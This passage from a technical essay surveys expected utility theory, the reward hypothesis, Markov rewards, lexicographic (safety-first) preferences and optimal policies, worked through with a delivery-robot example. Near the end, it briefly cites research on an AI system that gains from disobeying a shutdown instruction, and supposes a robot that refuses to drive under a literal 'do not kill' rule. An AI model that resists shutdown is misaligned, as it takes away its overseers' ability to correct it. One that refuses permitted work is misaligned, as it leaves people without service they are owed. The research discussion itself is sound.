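It follows that comparisons between outcomes that are certain do not determine u. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves a related result for language models, whose training data usually record only which of two responses to a prompt is better. If a developer's preferences over models are total and transitive and satisfy independence and continuity, no algorithm with only this information can always select the most preferred model from those available. In the paper's example, one model corrects a serious medical error on one prompt, and another makes small improvements on two prompts. Counting wins favours the second model, even if the medical correction matters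 far more.

Standard training methods estimate the size of an improvement from how often people choose it. Whitfill and Slocum object that people may choose a response nearly every time, whether it corrects a spelling mistake or dangerous medical advice. They propose asking people how much they would pay for each improvement, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. A model trained on these judgements predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on comparisons alone. This is weak evidence that payments measure utility, because training on payments should help a model predict payments anyway. Whitfill and Slocum also assume that utility is linear in money. The expected utility theorem suggests another way to measure the size of an improvement, which is to ask people to compare gambles.

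### The reward hypothesis

Expected utility theory bears on the reward hypothesis in reinforcement learning. This is Richard Sutton's claim that we can understand all goals and purposes as maximizing the expected total of a numerical signal the agent receives. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) combine this with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both are right, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build artificial intelligence. Bowling and colleagues look for the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds, rather than affirming or rejecting it.

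Whether a reward function can capture a goal depends on what counts as a goal. If a goal is a desired policy that picks one action in each state, a reward of +1 for following it and −1 for deviating is enough, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. A preference relation contains more information, because it also ranks the other policies against each other.

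Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference relation on distributions over finite histories of any length, including the empty history. The environment is not part of the goal. Since there is no fixed horizon, they count one policy as at least as good as another if, at every time step from some point on, its distribution over histories up to that step is at least as good as the other's.

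If rewards may depend on the whole history, the four conditions of the expected utility theorem are sufficient for rewards to capture the preferences, because the designer can give all of u(ω) as the reward at the last step. Two trajectories with the same last step can have different utilities, so this final reward may have to depend on earlier events, such as whether the robot crossed a playground.

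Bowling and colleagues spread the reward over time instead. When an event e follows a history h, the reward is the change in utility, u(h·e) − u(h). If the empty history has utility zero, these changes add up to the utility of the full history. They say the reward hypothesis holds trivially in this sense. But calculating the reward can require remembering the entire past, which may be beyond any agent or observer with limited resources.

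An agent may need the same memory to act well. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh describe an agent that reaches a state by either of two routes and then has two ways to continue. The expected utility conditions allow the best continuation to depend on the route, even if the route does not affect what can happen next. The conditions treat each trajectory as a separate object and do not restrict how the utilities of overlapping trajectories relate.

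### A reward for each step

To guarantee a Markov reward, one that depends only on the latest event, Bowling and colleagues add a condition they call temporal γ-indifference. Let e be an event, consisting of one observation and one action. Write e·τ for the history that begins with e and continues with τ, and e·A for the distribution that puts e before every history in A. The condition uses a number γ between 0 and 1, which may be different for each event. For all distributions A and B, it requires that:

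1/(1+γ) (e·A) + γ/(1+γ) B ~ 1/(1+γ) (e·B) + γ/(1+γ) A

In terms of utilities, this means u(e·A) − u(e·B) = γ(u(A) − u(B)), so putting e first multiplies every difference in utility between continuations by the same factor. Because the condition is stated with mixtures, it can compare the sizes of these differences without assuming numerical values for the outcomes.

When γ = 1, each mixture is a fair coin toss between two histories, one of which has e in front of it. The condition requires indifference about which history has e in front. Since e is equally likely in both mixtures, they differ only in which history comes later. A designer who would rather delay the worse history violates the condition for γ = 1.

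The per-step reward follows in a few lines. The first four conditions give a utility function u, and because its zero point is arbitrary, we can set the utility of the empty history to 0. Let r(e) be the utility of e alone. Now let A be a certain history τ and let B be the empty history. The two mixtures in the condition must have equal expected utilities:

1/(1+γ) u(e·τ) + γ/(1+γ) · 0 = 1/(1+γ) r(e) + γ/(1+γ) u(τ)

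Multiplying by 1 + γ gives:

u(e·τ) = r(e) + γu(τ)

Applying this repeatedly to a history of three events gives r(e₁) + γ(e₁)r(e₂) + γ(e₁)γ(e₂)r(e₃), which is a discounted sum of rewards. Conversely, if u has this form, then u(e·τ) − γu(τ) equals r(e) for every τ, and rearranging gives the condition.

For example, suppose e is a stop to recharge, with r(e) = −0.1 and γ = 0.5, and the robot's two possible continuations are worth 1 and 0.2. With the stop first, they are worth 0.4 and 0. The weights in the condition are 2/3 and 1/3, so the two mixtures have expected utilities 2/3 × 0.4 + 1/3 × 0.2 and 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1, which both equal 1/3.

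The rewards are unique up to a positive scale factor, and the preferences also determine the discount factor γ for each event. If γ = 1 for every event, the agent maximizes total reward. If γ is the same number below 1 for every event, the agent maximizes ordinary discounted reward. An event with γ = 0 cuts off all later reward, as at the end of an episode.

Some simple goals violate the condition. Suppose the robot makes two trips, each by the left or right path, and the designer wants it to alternate so that neither path wears out. The better path for the second trip is then whichever one the robot didn't take on the first. Because γ is never negative, putting a trip first can shrink or remove the difference between two continuations but can't reverse it, so no Markov reward can express this goal. Bowling and colleagues find the same problem in a counterexample from Abel and others (2021),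 where the acceptable policies take different actions in two states. The usual remedy is to add information to the observations. For example, if each observation includes the path of the previous trip, the designer can give a reward of 1 for every change of path.

Temporal γ-indifference also requires comparisons that a preference relation on Dist(Ω) does not contain. The histories e·τ and τ have different lengths, while all trajectories in Ω have the same length. A designer who has ranked complete deliveries would also have to rank them against shorter and longer ones.

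If those comparisons are available, finding the reward function takes relatively few of them, because the number needed grows with the number of possible events rather than with the far larger number of histories. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that sorts all the single events, and each event occurring twice in a row, from worst to best. It then finds the utility of each by searching for a gamble between the best and the worst that is exactly as good. The utility of a single event e gives r(e). The utility of e twice in a row is r(e) + γr(e), so γ can be calculated if r(e) is not zero. If r(e) is zero, both utilities are zero whatever γ is, so finding γ requires a different continuation after e.

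### Reward multipliers

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh start from a condition that is easier to interpret. They make the Markov assumption about the environment. Their condition, memorylessness, requires that if two distributions start from the same state, putting the same past in front of both does not change which is better. The proof that this restricts the utility function uses uniqueness. Fix an event e and consider the function that gives each continuation τ the value u(e·τ). By memorylessness, it ranks distributions over continuations exactly as u does, so it must be a positive affine transformation of u:

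u(e·τ) = r(e) + m(e)u(τ), with m(e) > 0

They call m(e) a reward multiplier. Unlike γ, it can be greater than 1. For example, if the robot picks up a second parcel for the same address, everything that happens afterwards might matter twice as much, so picking it up has a multiplier of 2. A constant discount factor below 1 can be interpreted as the probability that the task continues after each step, but a multiplier above 1 cannot, because no probability exceeds 1.

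Given the other four conditions, memorylessness is equivalent to temporal γ-indifference with positive γ. Bowling and colleagues state the equivalence for any non-negative γ, but their proof assumes that γ is positive, and the result needs that assumption. If γ(e) = 0, all continuations are equally good after e, even if some were better than others before e, which violates memorylessness.

The ordinary sum of rewards, with every multiplier equal to 1, requires a stronger condition that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call additivity. It applies to two gambles that each have some probability of starting with the same past, but whose continuations and other branches may differ. Replacing this past in both gambles with another that leads to the same state must never change which gamble is better. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh warn that estimating a reward function from an agent's behaviour may give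 poor results unless the agent's preferences satisfy additivity. A still stronger condition applies when only the start and end states matter, as in chess but not in figure skating. The utility of a trajectory is then the difference between a number for its final state and a number for its initial state. The robot's designer, who cares only about how the delivery ends, has preferences of this kind.

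### Frequencies of features

Colaço Carr and colleagues reach a per-step reward without comparing histories of different lengths. A feature is whatever an agent retains from its history, such as its last few observations. Given a non-negative weight γₜ for each time t, not all zero, they define the frequency of a feature x and an action a under a distribution D as a weighted average of the probabilities that they occur together:

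f(x, a | D) = Σₜ γₜ · Prob_D(feature x and action a at time t) / Σₜ γₜ

These frequencies add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution over feature–action pairs. A preference relation has a frequency embedding if its ranking of trajectory distributions depends only on their frequencies. More precisely, there must be a second preference relation, on distributions over feature–action pairs, that ranks B's frequencies at least as high as A's exactly when A ≼ B.

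Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that a relation embeds in this way into a total convex preorder satisfying interpolation if and only if some reward r(x, a) represents it through the expected sum of γₜr(xₜ, aₜ). The proof applies the expected utility theorem to the frequencies, which gives each feature–action pair a number r(x, a). The expected value of r under the frequencies is the expected sum of γₜr(xₜ, aₜ) divided by the sum of the weights γₜ.

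If the features don't include the previous path, an embedding can't represent the designer's preference that the robot alternate between paths. Compare an even chance of left–right or right–left with an even chance of left–left or right–right. Under both distributions, the robot takes the left path with probability ½ on each trip. The frequencies are therefore the same for any choice of weights, so an embedding makes the two distributions equally good, but the designer strictly prefers the one that alternates. Including the previous path among the features removes the problem, as it did for temporal γ-indifference.

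The weights here depend on the time, whereas γ in Bowling and colleagues' condition depends on the event. The reward is also less tightly determined, because some distributions over feature–action pairs are not the frequencies of any trajectory distribution, and different rankings of the pairs can agree on all the frequencies that do occur.

### The case for requiring every property

Bowling and colleagues give a reason for each of the theorem's conditions. They point out that totality allows indifference, and acknowledge that some theories do without the condition. They consider transitivity relatively straightforward, because no coherent goal involves cyclic preferences. The best-known defence is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone with such preferences worse off. Interpolation requires a break-even point, such as the coin bias at which a gamble between an apple and chocolate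 is as good as a banana.

Convexity has been the most controversial of the conditions. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend it by imagining that someone has already tossed the coin that decides between the common part and the rest, but has not revealed the result. The choice matters only if the coin did not select the common part, and in that case the person choosing should take the better option. That person should therefore take the better option even before learning the result.

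This reasoning can fail when a goal has a constraint. Suppose the designer wants the highest possible probability of arriving on time, but considers any distribution with a collision risk above 8% worse than every distribution within that limit. P has a 5% risk and Q has a 10% risk, so P is better. Now suppose that on half of all days the parcel reaches the depot too late, and the robot delivers it late without risk whichever policy it follows. The overall collision risk falls to 2.5% for P and 5% for Q. Both are now within the limit, so Q is better because its probability of arriving on time is 45%, compared with 25% for P. The robot should therefore plan to follow Q, but switch to P once it knows that the parcel is ready.

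Bowling and colleagues use a similar example against constrained goals. They introduce sequential consistency, which requires that the ranking of two ways to continue from a history stays the same when that history becomes certain. This property follows from convexity, and they think it is much harder to reject than convexity. The argument is strongest for an agent that can revise its plan. Someone who limits overall risk may care about the average over many days and deny that each day should meet the limit separately.

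Supporters of expected utility also point out that it allows many attitudes to risk. A person can turn down a gamble with a higher average payout because extra money matters less to them the more they have, and u can represent this. The theorem holds whether or not the person consciously calculates u. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had practically defined utility as the quantity whose expected value it is legitimate to calculate.

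Aversion to variance in utility or reward is different. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives a random reward of 0 or 1 and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the goal is the average total minus a large penalty for variance, the agent should choose whichever reward it did not receive, so that the total is always 1. They trace this dependence on the earlier reward to a violation of temporal γ-indifference and propose adding that reward to the observations. A reward function can then make the agent's best policy optimal, but it still cannot reproduce the goal's ranking, because the goal also violates convexity. With a penalty of four times the variance, a certain total of 0 scores 0, and so does a 0.75 chance of a total of 1, since 0.75 − 4 × 0.1875 = 0. Convexity requires an even mixture of the two to be exactly as good as each of them, but the mixture gives a total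 of 1 with probability 0.375 and scores about −0.56.

Some reinforcement learning methods give an agent a bonus for choosing its actions unpredictably. Expected utility over trajectories cannot express such a bonus, because a random choice between actions is never better than the best of them. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) instead applies the expected utility conditions only to lotteries over deterministic plans, where nature draws the plan before the agent acts, and adds a condition of dynamic consistency. The independence condition then doesn't apply to the agent's own randomization, so valuing that randomization need not violate it.

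Critics also object that people don't behave as the theory requires, and the Allais choices are the usual example. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, so irrational behaviour does not show that the goal lacks these properties. Another objection is that one number cannot capture several aims, such as a taxi's safety, punctuality and energy use. They reply that giving up a single number means giving up at least one of the conditions. Melvin Hausner's theorem, for example, allows several ranked utilities by dropping continuity.

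Claims about the result have become more modest since 2023. In September 2026, Abel, who also worked on the 2023 paper, and Ho restated it informally: a Markov reward function can represent preferences over policies if and only if those preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and temporal γ-indifference. They stress that the result also depends on assumptions about how preferences over outcomes determine preferences over policies, such as the rule that the preferred policy must eventually stay ahead. They call this rule one natural choice among others and suspect that the work so far is "just the tip of the iceberg". They classify constrained, risk-sensitive and lexicographic goals as more expressive than Markov reward.

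## The view that interpolation can be dropped: ranked priorities

A lexicographic order ranks options by one criterion and uses a second only to break ties. Such an order over trajectory distributions can have every property except interpolation. Its defenders think some outcomes, such as deaths or serious accidents, are so bad that no exchange rate between them and ordinary gains is acceptable, but interpolation requires such a rate to exist.

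### The tie-breaking relation

Colaço Carr and colleagues build their example from two functions on trajectories, u₁ and u₂, whose expected values under a distribution A are written u₁(A) and u₂(A). If u₁(A) < u₁(B), then B is strictly better than A. If u₁(A) = u₁(B), then A ≼ B exactly when u₂(A) ≤ u₂(B). They assume that u₁ is not constant and that some distributions tie on u₁ but differ on u₂, because otherwise one function would determine the whole ranking.

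For the delivery robot, let u₁ be −1 for a collision and 0 for the other endings, and let u₂ be 1 for arriving on time and 0 otherwise. The designer now prefers the lower collision risk and considers punctuality only when the risks are equal. P has a 5% collision risk and Q has a 10% risk, so the designer prefers P, even though Q's chance of arriving on time is 40 percentage points higher.

The relation is total because any two numbers can be compared. For transitivity, suppose A ≼ B and B ≼ C. Then u₁ cannot fall from A to B or from B to C. If it rises at either step, C has a higher u₁ than A. If it rises at neither, all three tie on u₁, and u₂ cannot fall at either step. In both cases, A ≼ C.

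Convexity holds because expected values are linear. Mixing A and B each with the same C multiplies the differences u₁(B) − u₁(A) and u₂(B) − u₂(A) by α. Each difference keeps its sign or stays zero, so the mixtures are ranked the same way as A and B.

Interpolation fails, as it did for the earlier designer who thinks any risk of a collision is worse than being late. For that designer, a gamble between a collision and arriving on time is worse than arriving late for certain if there is any chance of a collision, and better if there is none.

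The general proof is similar. Suppose A and B tie on u₁, B is better on u₂, and C has a different value of u₁. If C is better than both, B ranks between A and C, but no mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B, because every mixture either differs from B on u₁ or is A itself, which is worse than B. If C is worse than both, A ranks between C and B, but no mixture of C and B is exactly as good as A, because every mixture either differs from A on u₁ or is B itself, which is better than A.

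In the triangle of distributions, any move to the left is an improvement, no matter how far down it also goes. Height matters only between points that are equally far left, where the higher point is better, so no two different points are equally good.

### Hausner's theorem

In 1954, Melvin Hausner proved that dropping interpolation always leads to an order of this type, possibly with more than two criteria. For a finite Ω, his theorem is:

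A preference relation ≼ on Dist(Ω) is a total convex preorder if and only if some function u assigns each trajectory a vector of d numbers, for some d, such that A ≼ B exactly when the expected vector under A is lexicographically no greater than that under B.

One vector is lexicographically greater than another if it has the larger number in the first coordinate where they differ. When d = 1, this is ordinary expected utility.

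The proof can start from the earlier result that, under convexity, the ranking of A and B depends only on the direction from A to B. A direction is acceptable if moving along it never makes a distribution worse. McCarthy and colleagues describe the general form of this step, in which each convex preorder corresponds to exactly one convex cone of directions (a set closed under addition and multiplication by positive numbers). The remaining task is to find the coordinates one at a time.

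1. By totality, every direction or its opposite is acceptable. If all directions are acceptable, all distributions are equally good and a constant u represents the relation.
2. Otherwise, the cone does not fill the space, so it lies on one side of some flat surface through the origin. This means that there is a linear function f₁, not zero everywhere, that is never negative on an acceptable direction. If f₁ is positive for some direction, the opposite direction is not acceptable, so moving in that direction is a strict improvement.
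3. The function f₁ therefore settles every comparison except those where it is zero. The remaining directions form a space with one dimension fewer. The same argument applied there gives f₂, and so on, until only directions between equally good distributions remain.

Each of these linear functions comes from numbers attached to the trajectories, and those numbers are the coordinates of u. With n trajectories, the space of directions has n − 1 dimensions, so n − 1 coordinates are always enough. The robot's three endings need at most two coordinates, with f₁ measuring the fall in collision risk and f₂ the rise in on-time arrivals. Under interpolation, the tie-breaking argument shows that a second coordinate can never matter, so the process would end after f₁.

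*A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* derives the theorem by comparing preference intervals, the gaps between a worse option and a better one. Under Hausner's axioms, these intervals fall into classes that correspond to the levels of the order. For the robot, the gap between colliding and arriving late belongs to a higher class than the gap between arriving late and arriving on time.

If d is as small as possible, u is unique up to transformations of the form Au + b, where b is any vector and A is a lower triangular matrix with positive numbers on its diagonal. With two coordinates, every other representation v has the form:

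v₁ = a₁₁u₁ + b₁

v₂ = a₂₁u₁ + a₂₂u₂ + b₂, with a₁₁ > 0 and a₂₂ > 0

The number a₂₁ can take any value, because the second coordinate matters only when two distributions tie on u₁, and then a₂₁u₁ adds the same amount to both. So the designer could give a collision a second coordinate of 0, −1,000 or +1,000 without changing the ranking. Expected utility determines how many late deliveries are as bad as one collision, whereas under ranked priorities no number of late deliveries is as bad as one collision.

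### Why there is no ordinal representation

No function can map these vectors to single numbers and preserve their order. For each collision risk c with 0 ≤ c < 1, let L(c) be the distribution in which the robot collides with probability c and otherwise arrives late, and let H(c) be the one in which it collides with probability c and otherwise arrives on time. Suppose some φ represents the ranking. H(c) is better than L(c), so there is an interval between φ(L(c)) and φ(H(c)).

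These intervals never overlap. If c is less than c′, even L(c) is better than H(c′), so the whole interval for c lies above the one for c′. Each interval contains a rational number, and because the intervals are disjoint, these numbers are all different. But there are uncountably many values of c and only countably many rational numbers, so φ cannot exist.

The argument works for any total convex preorder that needs two or more coordinates. If A and B tie on u₁ but differ on u₂, and C has a different u₁, then mixing both A and B with C gives another pair with an interval between them for each weight on C below 1. Together with Hausner's theorem, this shows that a total convex preorder on Dist(Ω) has an ordinal representation only if it has an expected-utility representation. The "any chance of success" relation can have an ordinal representation without an expected-utility one because it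 isn't convex.

A larger number system avoids the problem. *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (Pedersen and Alexander, 2025) proves that any complete ranking of gambles that meets a coherence condition has an expected utility in some ordered field containing the real numbers. Such a field can include infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than every positive real number. If ε is an infinitesimal, the designer can value a collision at −1, a late arrival at 0 and an on-time arrival at ε. P is then worth −0.05 + 0.50ε and Q is worth −0.10 + 0.90ε, so P is better by 0.05 − 0.40ε, which is positive. This calculation has the form of expected utility, but an agent still has to compare the real parts first and the multiples of ε second.

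### Safety First

Hausner's theorem doesn't tell a designer how many coordinates to use or what they mean. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Adam Oberman look for a condition that leads to exactly two. They suppose that there is a critically unsafe outcome, o†, and call a distribution safe if it gives no probability to o† or to anything equally bad. Their Safety First axiom requires that, for all safe distributions A and B and every ε > 0:

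εo† + (1−ε)A ≺ B

They keep totality, transitivity and convexity for all distributions, but require interpolation only among safe ones.

The axiom compares risky distributions only with completely safe ones, and convexity extends it to pairs of risky distributions. P and Q share a 5% probability of collision, which convexity lets the designer cancel. After rescaling, the remainder of P gives a 0.526 probability of arriving on time and a 0.474 probability of arriving late. The remainder of Q gives a 0.947 probability of arriving on time and a 0.053 probability of a collision. Only the remainder of P is safe, so P is better.

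So safe outcomes have an ordinary utility function u′, and assigning the vector (0, u′(ω)) to each safe outcome ω and (−1, 0) to each unsafe one represents the whole ranking. The first coordinate of a distribution is its probability of safety minus 1. If u′ is 1 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late, P has the value (−0.05, 0.50) and Q has (−0.10, 0.90). All unsafe outcomes are equally bad in this model, so a designer who wants to distinguish hitting a pedestrian from hitting a bollard needs Hausner's more general theorem.

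### Rewards and policies

The next step in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* is to divide the vector into rewards. The derivation is the same as for the reward multipliers in the previous section, except that the transformation is now one that Hausner's theorem allows:

u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ)

The reward r(e) is now a vector, and the multiplier Γ(e) is a lower triangular matrix with a positive diagonal. If e ends the task, so that nothing afterwards matters, Γ(e) is the zero matrix.

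Under Safety First, a safe event that does not end the task changes the two coordinates as follows, where r(e) is now a single number:

u₁(e·τ) = u₁(τ)

u₂(e·τ) = (1 + u₁(τ))r(e) + γ(e)u₂(τ)

The factor 1 + u₁(τ) is 1 if the continuation is safe and 0 if it isn't, so the reward for e counts only if no disaster follows. This is necessary because all trajectories with a collision are equally bad, whatever the robot achieved beforehand. For example, suppose a recharging stop has r(e) = −0.1 and γ(e) = 1, and the robot then follows P. The second coordinate is 0.95 × (−0.1) + 0.50 = 0.405. Earlier work usually assumed a diagonal Γ, which keeps the coordinates separate and so cannot cancel earlier rewards.

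The general theorem gives a finite number of coordinates. This is always enough when Ω is finite, but it can fail if histories have no maximum length. Suppose only one event is possible, and a designer ranks distributions first by the probability that it never occurs, then by the probability that it occurs exactly once, then exactly twice, and so on, preferring the higher probability each time. This ranking is total, convex and memoryless, but it needs a separate coordinate for every length. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) uses spaces of infinitely long lexicographic vectors, which Hausner and Wendel introduced in 1952.

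To find an optimal policy, one can identify the actions that maximize the first coordinate in each state, delete all others, and then maximize the second coordinate using only the remaining actions. Shakerinava and colleagues use this method to prove that a single deterministic policy, which depends only on the current state, is optimal from every starting state. Their proof assumes that every diagonal entry of Γ is below 1, so it does not cover Safety First, where the first entry is 1. With a fixed horizon, the assumption is unnecessary because one can work backwards from the last step.

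Constrained decision processes, which maximize one quantity while keeping another within a limit, lack these guarantees. Suppose the earlier designer limits collision risk to 8%. Q exceeds the limit, and P leaves some of the permitted risk unused. The designer does best by following P with probability 0.4 and Q with probability 0.6, which gives a risk of exactly 8% and a 0.74 probability of arriving on time. An optimal policy may therefore have to randomize, and it may also depend on where the agent starts. Under a lexicographic order, a mixture of P and Q is never better than P. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* attributes the difference to independence, which lexicographic problems satisfy and constrained ones violate. A limit of zero would give safety absolute priority, but it cannot guide the choice when every policy carries some risk, whereas a lexicographic order still selects the safest policy.

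Some learning methods already use ranked objectives. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an agent that first minimizes the expected number of norm violations, then minimizes non-compliance with norms it treats as defeated, and then maximizes reward. *Multi-Objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards* (Xue et al., 2025) gives an algorithm with bounds on how much an agent loses while learning. The bound for the i-th objective includes the factor 1 + λ + … + λ^(i−1), where λ measures how strongly the objectives conflict, so the guarantees are weaker for lower-ranked objectives.

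### Replacing the order with a large weight

The main objection is that a designer can get the same behaviour from ordinary expected utility by giving collisions a very large penalty. Suppose the score is the probability of arriving on time minus M times the probability of a collision. P scores 0.50 − 0.05M and Q scores 0.90 − 0.10M, so P scores higher whenever M is above 8. In the triangle, M is the slope of the lines of equally good distributions. The lines get steeper as M grows, and the lexicographic order is the limit in which they are vertical.

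This works for any finite set of options. For each pair with different collision risks, we can divide the riskier option's lead in on-time arrivals, if it has one, by its extra risk. Any M above the largest of these ratios reproduces the lexicographic order. With a fixed horizon, an environment also has finitely many histories and deterministic policies, so for some M, the policy that maximizes the weighted score is also lexicographically best from every attainable history. A single reward is therefore enough for a designer who knows the environment and only needs the best policy. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* acknowledges that simpler scalar rewards may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

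But the required weight depends on the environment. Suppose a new route has the same on-time probability as Q and a collision risk of 5.1%. P is safer by only 0.1 percentage points, so M has to be above 0.40/0.001 = 400. If the new route's risk is 5.0001%, M has to be above 400,000. The difference in risk can be arbitrarily small, so no single M works for every environment.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, find the same problem without any differences in risk. They consider an AI system that should obey an instruction to shut down but otherwise work competently on its tasks. A fixed bonus for obeying is enough if it exceeds whatever the system could gain on a task by disobeying. But if disobeying lets the system complete k tasks, the bonus has to exceed the total gain from all of them,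 and k can be arbitrarily large. An infinite bonus doesn't help, because every obedient option would have the same infinite utility whether the system's work was good or bad. The paper instead uses a utility with two coordinates, obedience first and task performance second.

The large-weight objection therefore succeeds for one known environment but not for a goal that must apply in every environment. Critics can still doubt that anyone should want such a goal. When M is 400,000, the designer would already give up 400,000 on-time deliveries to prevent one collision, and a lexicographic order requires giving up any number of them.

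### Tiny risks

Absolute priority also lets very small differences in risk determine the choice. If the robot stays in the depot, it will certainly arrive late but cannot collide with anything. The lexicographic designer must prefer this to any route with a one in a billion chance of a collision. If every policy carries some risk, punctuality matters only when two risks are exactly equal. Exact ties are unlikely when an agent estimates risks from data, so it may never use the second criterion. Treating risks within one percentage point as equal would create ties but violate transitivity, as in the earlier example.

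Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that uncertainty threatens to make all theories of this kind irrelevant, absurdly demanding or paradoxical. If the robot's priority on avoiding collisions applies only when a collision is certain, it almost never applies. If it applies to every positive risk, the robot stays in the depot. If it applies only to risks above 1%, two deliveries that each carry a 0.6% risk are acceptable separately but not as a single plan, because their combined risk is about 1.2%. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty. Driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so a robot that takes "do not kill" literally might refuse to drive.

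*Moral priorities under risk* (2020) replies that theories with lexical priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. One way to make them less demanding is to ignore risks below some level, but this sacrifices convexity, the property that distinguished the lexical order from a constraint. If the designer ignores collision risks of up to 1%, a certain late arrival is better than a gamble with a 2% chance of a collision and a 98% chance of arriving on time. Mixing each option equally with a certain late arrival reduces the gamble's collision risk to 1%, which the designer ignores, so the mixture containing the gamble is now better.

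Another reply is that expected value theory has a similar problem. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) compares saving a life for certain with funding speculative research that has a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. Expected value theory favours the research. Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* calls a theory reckless if, for any payoff, however good, and any probability, however small, some larger finite payoff at that probability is better than the original payoff. This reply has less force when Ω is finite, because utilities are then bounded. With M = 1,000, a one in a million risk of a collision is as bad as a fall of 0.1 percentage points in the probability of arriving on time, and smaller risks matter proportionally less. Under a lexicographic order, no gain in punctuality can outweigh an increase in collision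 risk, however small the increase.

Critics also object that absolute priority would direct all resources to a narrow range of actions. The Center for Reducing Suffering, which defends giving extreme suffering priority over mild suffering, disputes this. Many activities do serve a first priority indirectly. For instance, maintaining the robot's brakes and training its operators reduce collisions without changing its route. But this only widens the range of useful actions, and even a small difference in risk still decides between them.

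The objection is weakest when an agent can satisfy the first criterion with certainty. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, the system either obeys the shutdown instruction or doesn't, so all obedient options tie and the system chooses between them by task performance. If some tasks had a small chance of damaging the shutdown mechanism, and the first criterion counted that chance, those ties would disappear and the system would again have to choose the task with the smallest risk.

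## The view that consistency is enough: optimal policies without a reward function

An agent can have an optimal policy even if no utility function expresses its goal. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that an optimal policy exists if the agent's preference relation is a total preorder that satisfies consistency, even if it satisfies neither convexity nor interpolation.

### A total preorder with no optimal policy

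A total preorder ranks every pair of distributions and contains no cycles, so one might expect it always to have an optimal policy. Colaço Carr and colleagues give a counterexample with two observations, o⁰ and o¹, two actions, a⁰ and a¹, and a horizon of 2. The first observation is always o⁰. Each later observation is o⁰ or o¹ with equal probability, whatever the agent does. Let h be the history (o⁰, a⁰, o⁰). The goal depends on how often the agent takes a¹:

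- If every possible trajectory begins with h, φ is the expected number of times the agent takes a¹.
- Otherwise, φ is minus that number.

A higher φ is better, so φ is an ordinal representation and the relation is a total preorder.

From the start, no policy can make h certain, because the second observation may be o¹. The best plan is therefore never to take a¹, which gives φ = 0. Under this plan, the agent reaches h half of the time and takes a⁰ there. But once the agent is at h, every possible trajectory begins with h, so taking a¹ gives φ = 1 and taking a⁰ gives φ = 0. An optimal policy would have to be best both from the start and from h, so none exists.

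The relation violates consistency. Consider two trajectories that begin with h, one ending with a¹ and the other with a⁰. The one ending with a¹ is better, because its φ is 1 and the other's is 0. Suppose we mix each equally with a trajectory in which the agent takes a⁰ twice but observes o¹ after the first action. Neither mixture makes h certain, so φ is −½ for the mixture with a¹ and 0 for the other, which reverses the ranking. Colaço Carr and colleagues use a third trajectory that starts with o¹, which never happens in this environment. An attainable trajectory gives a more direct counterexample, because their theorem requires consistency only among attainable trajectories.

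The delivery robot has the same problem under the earlier 8% limit on collision risk. Policy Q is the best plan before the robot knows whether the parcel is ready, but it exceeds the limit once the robot learns that the parcel is ready.

A total preorder can also lack an optimal policy when there is only one decision to make. Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, gives an example with two objectives. One action earns 1 unit of the first objective and the other earns 1 unit of the second, so an agent that takes the first action with probability p earns p and 1 − p on average. The designer values average amounts x and y at x/2 + y, plus a bonus of 1 if x is positive. For every positive p the value is 2 − p/2, so a smaller positive p is always better, but at p = 0 the bonus disappears and the value drops to 1. Every policy is therefore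 worse than some other policy. The example also violates consistency, because the first action is better than the second, by 1.5 to 1, but mixing each equally with the first action reverses the order, giving 1.5 and 1.75.

### The theorem and its proof

Write D^π(h·a) for the distribution over trajectories when the agent takes action a at history h and follows π afterwards. The theorem of Colaço Carr and colleagues is:

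Suppose that ≼, restricted to distributions over attainable trajectories, is a total consistent preorder. Then:

1. Some deterministic policy is optimal.
2. A policy π is optimal if D^π(h·a) ≼ D^π(h) for every attainable history h before the horizon and every action a.

Part 2 gives a one-step test. It's enough to check that changing one action and then returning to π never improves the result, without comparing π with every other policy.

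The proof uses the fact that actions and observations both produce mixtures. If h·(a, o) is the history h followed by action a and observation o, then:

D^π(h·a) = Σₒ ρ(o | h, a) D^π(h·(a, o))

D^π(h) = Σₐ π(a | h) D^π(h·a)

It also uses the earlier result that, under consistency, replacing parts of a many-part mixture with others that are at least as good never makes the mixture worse.

To prove part 2, suppose that π passes the test, and let π′ be any other policy. We work backwards from the horizon. At the horizon the trajectory is complete, so both policies give the same distribution. Now take an earlier attainable history h, and suppose that π is at least as good as π′ from every attainable history one step longer.

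- D^π′(h) is a mixture of the distributions D^π′(h·(a, o)). Replacing each of them with D^π(h·(a, o)) never makes the mixture worse. The agent now chooses its next action according to π′ and then follows π, so the result is the mixture of the distributions D^π(h·a) with weights π′(a | h).
- By the test, D^π(h) is at least as good as each D^π(h·a). Replacing each of them with D^π(h) never makes the mixture worse, and a mixture of copies of D^π(h) is just D^π(h).

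By transitivity, D^π′(h) ≼ D^π(h). Repeating the argument one step at a time covers every attainable history back to the first observation.

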